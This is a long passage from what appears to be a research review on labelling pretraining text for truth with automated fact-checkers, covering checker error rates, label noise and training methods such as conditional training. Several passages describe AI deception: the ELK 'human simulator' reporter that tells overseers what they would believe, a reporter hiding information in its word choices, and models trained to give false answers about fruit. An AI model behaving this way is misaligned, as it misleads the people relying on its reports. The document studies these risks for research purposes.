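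In the other 15 cases the judge itself abstained, often because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. Sometimes the evidence showed that a story had started on a satirical website. The annotators counted this as refuting the story, but the judge abstained because there was no evidence about the event itself. A developer would have to decide which standard the labels should follow.

Pavlíček and colleagues then had the same checker search the full collections, which contained nearly 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large set of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC, where it ended at 36%.

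Almost all of the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small stores and 14 with the full encyclopedia. The small stores often held nothing on the subject, so it was easy to see that evidence was missing. The encyclopedia nearly always has something on the subject, and the judge tended to treat that as enough to settle the claim. With the encyclopedia, 48 of the 51 errors on these claims were definite verdicts. In a corpus, such errors would replace "unknown" with a confident "true" or "false".

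On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the number of refuted claims that the checker recognised fell from 42 to 20 out of 66. A better search would have helped with only some of them. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the 100 claims, but the archived collection contained every cited page for only 39.

More searching did not clearly help either. When Pavlíček and colleagues let the model ask follow-up questions, plan its questions in advance or choose its own searches, accuracy changed by no more than chance could explain. In a repeat run on the full collections, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims, although its input was identical for 292 of them. A labeller like this could mark one copy of a sentence true and another copy false.

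Larger judges were not always more accurate. Ten models with up to 122 billion parameters read identical evidence, and their accuracy on AVeriTeC ranged from 48% to 72%, with an earlier set-up of the 9-billion-parameter model scoring highest. The researchers ran all ten on their own hardware, so the comparison does not cover the strongest commercial models. They had also used the 293 claims while developing the checker, so the exact scores might not hold for new claims.

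### Claims that the model has not seen before

Rothermel and colleagues tested stronger models on claims from the first three months of 2026, after every model's training data ended. The models had to rate each claim as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain, using only evidence from before the claim appeared.

| Model | Correct without web search | Correct with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
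| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 50.2% |

The acceptable claims are machine-written corrections of false ones, but Rothermel and colleagues saw no noticeable sign that they were easier for models to judge. Many of the claims involve pictures or videos, but Claude Opus 4.6 with search made errors of about the same size on text-only claims.

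These scores are far better than SANCTUARY's on most of its datasets, and they came from general models with an ordinary search tool. Specialised fact-checking programs did not improve the scores when they used the same models, and one, Loki, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 89.6% to 52.0%. None of the models in these tests of truth is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so 90% may not be the limit.

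The same study shows how much models depend on memory when they can't search. For claims from 2020 to 2026, the average squared error was roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's training data ended and more than 0.8 on later ones. A model that always answered "completely uncertain" would have an error of at most 1.

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus is older than the model that labels it, but the model's scores on old rumours may not show how accurately it can label obscure claims. The model may remember the published fact-check of an old rumour. If nobody wrote about the age of a county's bridge outside the county archive, a claim about it is as unfamiliar to the model as this morning's news. For obscure claims, the scores on recent ones are therefore probably the better guide.

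Checking some claims requires a calculation whose result is not on any web page. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 80 real databases on subjects such as schools, crime and sport. The average claim comes with about 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far too many for a language model to read, so the model has to write programs that query the database. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%, and models also had trouble reporting when the database could not settle a claim.

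The tourist guide's figure of 4,000 vehicles a day would be such a claim if the only evidence were the records of a traffic counter. A web search would return other people's statements of the figure. A checker that accepts these statements is following its sources, even when its verdict is correct.

### Too much caution and too little

A checker can also err by giving no verdict. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, examined this with 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025. A language model wrote the claims and people reviewed them. Each claim came with three sets of evidence: one from at least three days before the event, one up to the day of the event, and one up to three days after it.

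Evidence up to the day itself contradicted 1,390 false claims. GPT-5.2 called 83.2% of these fake, 10.6% ambiguous and only three (0.2%) real, and gave no answer for the other 6.0%. Calling a false claim ambiguous or giving no answer does less harm to truth labels than calling it real, because the claim is labelled "unknown" instead of "true". It still leaves the corpus with fewer examples labelled "false".

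The same caution is correct when the evidence is missing. Three days before the events, the right answer for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims was "ambiguous". At that stage, GPT-5.2 labelled 80.7% of all the claims correctly. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, labelled only 23.7% correctly because it kept calling claims real or fake without evidence.

Pavlíček and colleagues' checker abstained on claims for which it had all the evidence. When it had a whole encyclopedia to search, it also gave definite verdicts on claims that the evidence could not settle. A developer therefore has to measure how often a checker abstains both when the evidence is sufficient and when it is not.

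### How often people agree on the verdict

All of these scores treat a human verdict as the right answer, so their reliability is limited by how well people agree. Researchers often measure agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Usmanova and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.33 for the people who judged the evidence in the ClimateFEVER test set.

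Two Claude models also reviewed 40 claims on which a checker had apparently made a mistake. Both models attributed 38% of the cases to a wrong or debatable human label. They agreed with each other in 72% of cases (a kappa of 0.55), so their judgments are weak evidence too.

Many of the debatable cases depend on how strictly one reads a sentence. One claim was that a protein regulates inflammation, but the word in the abstract was "modulates". Another claim correctly stated that carbon dioxide levels were higher in pre-industrial eras, but readers could take it to imply that the present warming is natural. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that a difference of less than about five points between two checkers may be due only to noise in the labels.

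Rothermel and colleagues report a much higher figure of 97.5%, the share of 204 claims for which human and automatic ratings fell into the same broad category. But the models were only converting a fact-checker's finished verdict to a common scale, which is much easier than reaching the verdict.

A labeller would most like to know how often two professional fact-checkers reach the same verdict when they investigate the same claim separately, but none of these studies measured that. The figures from annotators are a rough substitute, and they suggest that disagreement is most common where the evidence partly supports a claim.

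### What accuracy means for a label

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, so it labels 40 false claims and 95 true ones "false". Only 30% of those 135 claims are false. The checker passes the other 865 claims as true, and 10 of them (1.2%) are false.

The checker labels 40 false claims and 855 true ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89.5%. A program that labelled every claim "true" would be right 95% of the time but worthless as a labeller, because it would never find a false claim.

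The results depend heavily on the base rate of false claims. Throughout the table below, the checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

| False claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false | Claims passed | Share of passed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 893 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 865 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 760 | 5.3% |
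| 500 | 450 | 89% | 550 | 18% |
| 900 | 730 | 99% | 270 | 67% |

A false claim is eight times as likely to be flagged as a true one (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by eight. If the odds start at 1 to 19, a flag raises them to 8 to 19, which is about a 30% chance that the claim is false.

Test sets usually contain a large share of false claims, which puts them in the lower half of the table. Half of the claims in Rothermel and colleagues' test set are unacceptable, and two-thirds of those in Pavlíček and colleagues' AVeriTeC sample are refuted. Collections of published fact-checks contain even more false claims. A checker whose "false" verdicts are reliable on such a test can be wrong in most of its "false" verdicts on ordinary text, where fewer claims are false.

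GauntletScore reports more realistic rates, although they come from grounded checks. It rejected 77.2% of unsupported claims and 18.1% of supported ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, a checker with those rates would flag about 211 claims, of which about 39 (18%) would actually be false.

At this base rate, a checker that still caught 80% of false claims could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of true ones if 90% of its "false" labels were to be correct. A developer who wants reliable "false" labels should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch more falsehoods. The checker could label a claim "false" only when it is very confident, and label doubtful claims "unknown".

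"True" labels are easier to get right because most claims are true. In the first example, 5% of all claims are false, compared with 1.2% of those that pass the check. That may be good enough for a developer who mainly wants the model to write text like the examples labelled "true". But the model also has to learn how the two labels differ, and 95 of the 135 claims labelled "false" are true.

Labelling whole pages instead of single claims makes false alarms more common. If errors are independent, a page with 20 true claims has an 88% chance of receiving at least one wrong flag. If one flag is enough to mark the whole page "false" or "mixed", few accurate pages of that length will keep the label "true".

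Checking the flagged claims again would improve the labels and takes little extra work, because there are only 135 of them. If the second checker has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it will confirm 32 of the 40 false claims and about 10 of the 95 true ones. About 77% of the remaining "false" labels would then be correct.

The two checks are unlikely to be fully independent, however. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence, the models wrongly abstained on many of the same claims. A second check is likely to help more if it uses different evidence as well as a different model. A second check also does nothing about the 10 false claims that passed the first time. If they passed because most available pages repeat them, as with the Roman bridge, they will probably pass another search of the same pages.

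## What a model learns from the labeller's mistakes

If most web pages repeat a false claim, a labeller that relies on those pages will probably mark it "true". A model trained on these labels can learn to predict that mistake and repeat it. Mistakes with no pattern do much less harm, because they average out over many labels.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeller marks each true claim "false" with probability *a* and each false claim "true" with probability *b*, whatever the claim says. A claim can then get the label "true" in two ways. Either it is true and the labeller gets it right, or it is false and the labeller gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives:

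P(marked true | claim) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × P(true | claim)

The hypothetical checker in the previous section flagged 10% of true claims and missed 20% of false ones, so *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2.

| Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the labeller marks it "true" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 95% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

A model that predicts these labels as well as possible gives every claim between a 20% and a 90% chance of being marked "true". It still ranks claims correctly by how likely they are to be true. A developer who knows *a* and *b* can recover the real probabilities by subtracting *b* from the model's predictions and dividing the result by 1 − *a* − *b*. Without this correction, the developer might accept every claim with a prediction above 50%, including some with only a 43% chance of being true.

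The ranking stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1, the labeller marks true and false claims "true" at the same rate, so the labels carry no information. Above 1, the ranking reverses.

Random errors also increase the number of labels a model needs. In this example, the labeller marks 90% of true claims and 20% of false claims "true", a gap of 70 percentage points instead of the 100 a perfect labeller would produce. Measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision takes about twice as many labels (1/0.7² ≈ 2). If the gap were 10 points, it would take about 100 times as many.

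### Systematic errors

The ranking can fail when the error rates depend on the claim. For example, a labeller who trusts guidebooks might be right about everything except the age of a stone bridge, which dates from 1790 but which the guidebooks call Roman. The labeller never marks the claim that the bridge dates from 1790 as "true" (*a* is 1) and always marks the claim that it is Roman as "true" (*b* is 1). A model that predicts these labels perfectly will rank the false claim above the true one.

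A model can learn the labeller's mistakes even when the labels are highly accurate overall. Suppose 2% of a million labels are wrong, all because the labeller trusts guidebooks. A model that always predicts the truth will disagree with 20,000 labels, so training favours a model that predicts what the labeller would say, which can match every label. Extra labels made in the same way don't help, because they only provide more evidence of the labeller's habits.

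Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared a labeller's own mistakes with random errors in equally accurate labels. They recorded the internal features a language model computed for a set of science questions. A simple classifier that could use only some of these features labelled the questions, and they trained a second classifier, which could use all of them, on those labels. The second classifier could reproduce every mistake the labeller made, and it was hardly more accurate. They then made equally inaccurate labels by flipping correct ones at random. A classifier trained on these became much more accurate than its labels.

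Whether an error is random also depends on the model that learns from it. A small model may be unable to predict which claims a labeller will get wrong, while a larger one may learn that the labeller always accepts what guidebooks say. Burns and colleagues likewise argue that researchers have to judge a labeller's errors relative to the model they are training.

### Learning the facts or learning the labeller

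In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed how to get an AI system to report facts that it represents internally but that people cannot see. In their example, an AI system controls an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, even though nobody watching the footage could see it.

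An obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
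- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever the person would be right, so the training cases can't distinguish them. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Truth labels leave the same ambiguity, as in the earlier example of the engineer who judges computer code.

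Labelling errors favour the human simulator, because it can copy any systematic error and so fit the labels better. Christiano and colleagues conclude that their method in some sense needs labels with no systematic error. But they gave more attention to the case where every label is correct. Both kinds of reporter then fit the labels equally well, so the result depends on which kind the training process tends to find. If it tended to find the direct translator, it would still do so with a small number of errors. For example, if the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, they would expect it to tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The hypothetical checker's "true" labels were wrong 1.2% of the time, which is more than 100 times that rate.

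This is a worst-case analysis, in which a method fails if there is any plausible way for a system to defeat it. A method that fails by this standard might still work on many real models. But pretraining has already taught language models to predict what people write, which is a reason to expect them to learn something like the human simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking such a model whether it is now completely honest. The model answers yes because it predicts that this is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

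The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better training methods. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main type of proposal. One type rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state even when the footage was the same. A human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the footage. Another type rewarded answers that were useful to a second AI system, but a reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of words while still giving false answers.

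### An experiment with false answers about fruit

In 2023, a team of AI safety researchers tested whether language models would pick up a labeller's systematic errors. Using questions about short passages of text, they trained one model to judge answers correctly and another on labels reversed for every question about fruit. They then trained other models to answer questions, either by having them imitate the answers that the flawed judge accepted or by using its score as a reward.

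The models learned to give false answers about fruit. Larger models were better at giving false answers only about fruit, and they needed fewer examples to learn this. GPT-3.5 gave similar results whether fruit made up 25% or 75% of its training questions. When all the training questions were about fruit, the models gave false answers on other subjects too.

Some answers suggest that the models still had the correct information. GPT-3.5 answered that apples are high in potassium after reading that they are low in it, and that they are not a good source after reading the opposite. It had to use the content of both passages to contradict them. It also stated that bananas are green, but chose a banana when asked to suggest something yellow for a still life. In another scenario that called for something yellow, it chose an apple. These were individual examples, and the researchers did not measure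 how often a model contradicted itself.

Training changed the models' answers more than their ability to work out the correct ones. Putting two correctly answered questions on other subjects before each test question raised the share of truthful answers from 15% to 48% for a version of Llama 2 trained only on fruit, and from 13% to 27% for GPT-3.5.

A real labeller's systematic mistakes are harder to learn than this experiment's rule of reversing every answer about fruit, so they should do less harm. But the experiment used fruit because pretraining text is mostly right about it. When labellers share a popular misconception, the pretraining text and the labels both tend to repeat it, so the model may have no correct belief to use instead.

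### When a model outperforms its labeller

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI also found evidence that a model can do better than its labeller. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

They measured what fraction of the gap between the small model and this comparison model was closed by the larger model, which was trained on the small model's flawed labels. If the small model scores 60%, the comparison model 90% and the larger model 75%, the larger model has closed half of the gap. If it copied the small model perfectly, it would also score 60% and close none of the gap.

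Across 22 sets of language tasks, the larger models almost always outperformed their labellers. When the smallest model labelled the data for the largest, GPT-4, GPT-4 typically closed about 25% of the gap between the labeller's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues attributed the improvement to pretraining. The larger model could often already do the task, so the labels only had to indicate which task the researchers wanted.

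They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. This raised the figure from 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the model copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes. The term would presumably also strengthen misconceptions the model already held confidently.

The models closed less of the gap on other tasks. They usually closed only about 10% of it when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and almost none of it on chess puzzles when the labeller was a very small model.

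Longer training also made the models copy more errors. When the labeller was much smaller than the model, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers needed correct labels to identify that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the larger model's errors depend heavily on how accurate the labeller is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training for too long on the labels.

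This is a serious problem for labels in pretraining text. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a model that simply fits the labels should learn to imitate the labeller perfectly. On the earlier estimate, labelling one document in a thousand in the 24-trillion-token collection would still produce about 480 million labelled claims. The model would also be trained on those labels while it was still learning about the world, whereas the larger models in these experiments had already finished pretraining.

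Language models may also copy a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues used small models as labellers and found that the larger the model they trained, the less often it copied the labeller's mistakes. But they caution that the models they trained had not learned to predict small models' output, whereas every language model is trained to predict what people write.

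One of their results suggests a way to use a few reliable labels alongside many flawed ones. They used correct labels to train linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original models, and new probes averaged 78% after the models had trained on flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to find in the models' activations, even where the models had learned to output wrong ones.

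### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also discard the labels that are most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that a labelling model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations at the end of the answer. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then used it to score the same model's answers to other questions. They kept only the highest-scoring answers and trained a larger model on those.

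The table gives some of the results. The middle columns show the results of training on the labelling model's answers, chosen either at random or by trust score. The number of training examples was the same for both methods and for the correct labels.

| Task and larger model | Labelling model's score | Larger model, random labels | Larger model, trusted labels | Larger model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
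| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones in five of eight comparisons, better in one and worse in two. When Qwen3-0.6B was the labelling model, about 98% of the labels the network kept were correct. In mathematics, only about 69% were correct, and random labels worked nearly as well. The Qwen result in chess shows that choosing good examples can matter more than correcting every label. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the trusted moves with the official answers, the larger model's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%.

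The network needs correct labels. For general knowledge, the researchers took them from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and applied the network to five other multiple-choice collections. For mathematics, they also applied it to a different collection from the one that supplied the labels, but for chess both sets of puzzles came from the same source. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Labels from another subject can therefore be enough, but the task format probably has to be similar.

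The number of correct labels matters too. In chess, a network trained on 100 labelled examples gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 76% of the time. With 50,000 examples the figure was 96%.

A developer could train such a network on claims that experts had checked carefully, then use it to filter a cheap labeller's verdicts on other claims. But the training claims would have to include some on which the usual sources are wrong. If the experts also believed the guidebooks, the network would learn to accept the labeller's answer that the bridge is Roman.

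### Claims that no labeller can check

The simplest way to label a claim that nobody can check is to mark it "unknown". Christiano and colleagues similarly proposed penalising their reporter only when a person was confident that its answer was wrong. They also suggested training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, so that the person could decline to judge. Finally, they proposed looking for the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour in disputed cases, and rechecking or removing them.

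Marking claims "unknown" can leave a lot of text without a verdict. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of correct labels to choose a minimum trust score that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and only 16% of the labels met it. Marking claims "unknown" also does nothing about the labeller's confident mistakes.

The model then has to extend what it learned from easy claims to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on easy and moderately difficult puzzles but did no better than before on the hardest ones. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Claims about obscure history may be more like the hard chess puzzles, because learning which common claims are true doesn't supply the date an unfamiliar bridge was built.

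A labeller can check a prediction once the outcome is known. If the tourist guide of 2011 predicted that the council would sell the bridge by 2015, nobody could have checked this at the time, but a labeller can now look at the sale records. Much pretraining text is old enough for its predictions to have come true or failed. A developer can also use outcomes to measure a labeller's systematic errors, by having the labeller judge predictions using only evidence from before the event and then comparing those judgements with what happened.

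A forecast that gives rain a 70% chance isn't wrong just because the day stays dry, so the developer has to judge many such forecasts together. The developer can also learn little from outcomes about why something happened or what would have happened otherwise, and can't use them to find out when a bridge was built if its records are lost. Somebody also has to observe the outcome correctly, which is difficult in the vault example because the footage taken after the theft still shows the diamond.

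Mathematical claims can have labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A person or an AI system writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks every step. This can establish results that the labeller couldn't have judged unaided. The same method can show that a computer program meets a formal specification. If nobody has found a proof, the claim stays "unknown", because labelling it "false" requires a proof of its negation.

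A proof covers only the formal statement. If a textbook's theorem applies to all numbers but the formal version covers only positive ones, the checker may accept the proof even though the textbook's claim is false, so someone has to check that the two versions match. Proof also can't establish facts about the world, such as a bridge's age, without assuming other facts that themselves need evidence.

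### Labels from a model's own confidence

When there is no outside evidence, a developer can try to use the model's own confidence in a claim. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, measured this confidence for each claim in a longer answer. They first had GPT-3.5 turn the claim into a question with one clear answer. For example, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" is too vague, because "basketball" might also be a reasonable answer.

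The model then answered the question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The claim's confidence score was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 15 of the 20 agreed, the claim scored 0.75. The researchers averaged the scores of all the claims in each long answer and trained the model to give answers with higher averages.

One set of scores measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other measured the model's confidence, meaning how consistently it answered. Only the Wikipedia scores led the model to make more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones on both biographies and medical questions. The confidence scores narrowly missed that standard. They are easier to extend to new subjects because they need no reference text, but a misconception gets a perfect score if the model repeats it in all 20 answers.

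*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) estimates the model's confidence from its internal activations. Three models with about 7 billion parameters wrote texts about people, plots and medical terms. A program split the texts into claims and removed those that seemed wrong, and the models then trained on the rest. One version of the program compared each claim with a Wikipedia text, and the other used a probe that predicted from the model's activations whether the claim was correct.

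The probe gave better results in all nine combinations of model and subject, although in one case the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The figures for Mistral's biographies were typical of the order:

| Training text for Mistral | Correct claims in new biographies |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| The model's own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% |
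| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

The text filtered using the probe contained more errors than the text filtered using Wikipedia, yet the model trained on it was more accurate. One likely reason is that training a model on correct facts it hadn't already learned makes it more likely to state other things it hasn't learned. The comparison with the original model is less informative, because the researchers made all the training texts short. After training with the probe, Mistral's biographies contained about 11 claims on average instead of 63, and it declined to answer 29% of the time.

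The probe also depended on a labeller. It was trained on verdicts from an automated checker that compared claims with Wikipedia. The same checker scored the final answers, so a claim counted as "correct" in these tests if Wikipedia supported it.

These methods were designed to elicit what a model had already learned by the end of pretraining, but pretraining itself is supposed to teach the model new information. A filter based on the model's own confidence would tend to reject the builder's accounts and accept the guidebooks, because the model had already been trained on many guidebooks that call the bridge Roman.

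## Ways to train on the labels

A developer with a labelled corpus could delete the text marked false. Most other methods keep that text and change what the model learns from it. In the best-known comparison, putting a label before each sentence worked better overall than deleting the marked text. But those labels marked offensive language, private details and untidy code, which are much easier to detect than false claims.

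### What the model sees

Take two sentences about the hypothetical bridge: "The bridge is made of stone. The Romans built it." The first is true, but the second is false because the bridge dates from 1790. The table assumes that the labeller gets both right.

| Method | What the model sees | How the text counts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The bridge is made of stone. The Romans built it. | Both sentences count equally |
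| Filtering | The bridge is made of stone. | Only the true sentence counts |
| Loss weighting | The bridge is made of stone. The Romans built it. | The false sentence counts for less |
| Unlikelihood training | The bridge is made of stone. The Romans built it. | Training makes the false sentence less probable |
| Conditional training | True: The bridge is made of stone. False: The Romans built it. | Both sentences count equally |
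| Source information | Source: county tourist guide. The bridge is made of stone. The Romans built it. | Both sentences count equally |
| Rewriting | The bridge is made of stone. It dates from 1790. | Both sentences count equally |

Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss, which is the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over the whole corpus. Filtering uses the same loss but leaves out the text marked false. The model then misses anything else that text could have taught it, such as the fact that many people believe the bridge is Roman.

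Loss weighting multiplies each sentence's contribution to the training loss by a weight. One version uses the weight exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the labeller's score for the sentence and *β* controls how much the score matters. If a true sentence scores 1 and a false one scores 0, the true one counts about 2.7 times as much when *β* is 1, and about 55 times as much when *β* is 0.25. A very small *β* therefore has nearly the same effect as filtering out the low-scoring sentences.

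For a sentence marked false, unlikelihood training maximises the sum of log(1 − P(token | earlier tokens)), which lowers the probability of every token in the sentence. Most of those tokens don't make the sentence false. In "The bridge dates from 1690", only the year is wrong, but training also makes "dates from" less likely to follow "The bridge".

Conditional training adds the labels to the training text without changing the training objective. The model learns which sentences tend to follow each label. The developer then starts the model's output with "True:", and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed that label in training. At the start of each new sentence, the program running the model can insert "True:" again or block "False:", as in Dearnaley's proposal. The program removes the labels before the user sees the text.

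### Labels for offensive text, private details and code style

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several of these methods with ordinary pretraining. They used three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- For offensive language, a small classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
- For private information, a program counted details such as email addresses, phone numbers and people's names.
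- For code style, a standard tool counted breaches of the official style guide for the programming language Python.

Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards. For conditional training, the researchers put a "good" label before each sentence or line of code that scored above a threshold and a "bad" label before the others. In the toxicity task, only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so most of the text labelled "bad" was harmless.

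Each model generated 4,096 short texts. Models trained with labels were given only the "good" label as a prompt, and the others were given no prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but did little to reduce private information or improve code style.

The researchers tried two forms of loss weighting, and both helped only slightly. In the toxicity task, *β* was 1 and the scores ran from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 (certainly harmless), so with the simple weight described above, a certainly toxic sentence still counted 37% as much as a certainly harmless one. That may be why the effect was small, although the researchers chose this setting as the best of those they tried.

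Filtering was very good at removing unwanted text, coming first or second on every task and beating conditional training on code style. Its weakness was general ability, which Korbak and colleagues measured mainly by how well a model predicted text written by GPT-3 or a related model for code. On private information and code style, filtering lost more ability by this measure than any other method.

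This is probably because filtering left the model with less variety to learn from. The researchers kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and repeated them about four times to reach the same number of tokens. A model trained with labels could learn grammar and facts from all the documents, and the "good" label still kept its output clean. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

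Code was an exception. When models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining, and conditional training did worse. Deleting text can therefore harm performance less than labelling it, even though labelling keeps more of the data.

Labelling each sentence or line worked much better than putting one label on a whole document, which supports labelling small units for truth as well. Using labels from the start of training also helped. In the private-information task, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better, while a model trained with labels only in the second half scored 0.0018.

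Training can use labels from the start even if only some of the text is labelled. Korbak and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining text.

Conditional training does not remove the model's ability to write the unwanted text. The researchers used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would produce bad output. For toxicity and private information, these prompts were far less effective on models trained with labels than on ordinary models, but they kept getting more effective. The models trained with labels also tended to write toxic text when the "bad" label came first. A model trained on truth labels could presumably write fluent falsehoods after the label "False:", so its developer would have to stop users from setting that label.

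### Labelling the source instead of the claim

Web pages already come with one kind of label, the site's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put this address before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. They called the method MeCo.

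They tested it on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and it improved average scores at every size. The main experiment used a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text. Its average score on ten tests was 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text. Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A model that skipped the final phase and saw addresses throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

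Addresses apparently help by showing the model which documents belong together, rather than by telling it which sites are reliable. To test whether the addresses' meaning mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string of characters, using the same string for every page from a site. The average score was again 56.7%. Short topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well, at 56.6%. The model may still learn which groups are useful, but only from the documents themselves.

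Truth labels divide text into groups, and that division alone might raise test scores, whatever the labels mean. A developer could check this by training a second model on arbitrary labels that divide the text into groups of the same sizes. Only an improvement over that model would be evidence that the meaning of the truth labels had helped.

With MeCo, the score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary pretraining reached 37.8% with either more text or better-selected text. Each result comes from a single training run, so the remaining difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence that web addresses make a model more truthful.

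One advantage of real addresses over random strings is that a developer can use their meaning to steer the model. On a set of common-sense questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Addresses of sites that didn't exist also improved average scores, presumably because the model responded to words in them, such as "fact" and "quiz". A label that reads "true" could work the same way, by prompting the model to write in the style of a quiz or an encyclopedia.

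### When the label is missing

A model that has relied on labels in training may do worse without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages, where they could control exactly what a label revealed. They built each grammar by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. A label before a sentence could reveal one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sentences had this information, and the other half had blanks in its place.

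The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without a label, and counted how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens | After 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
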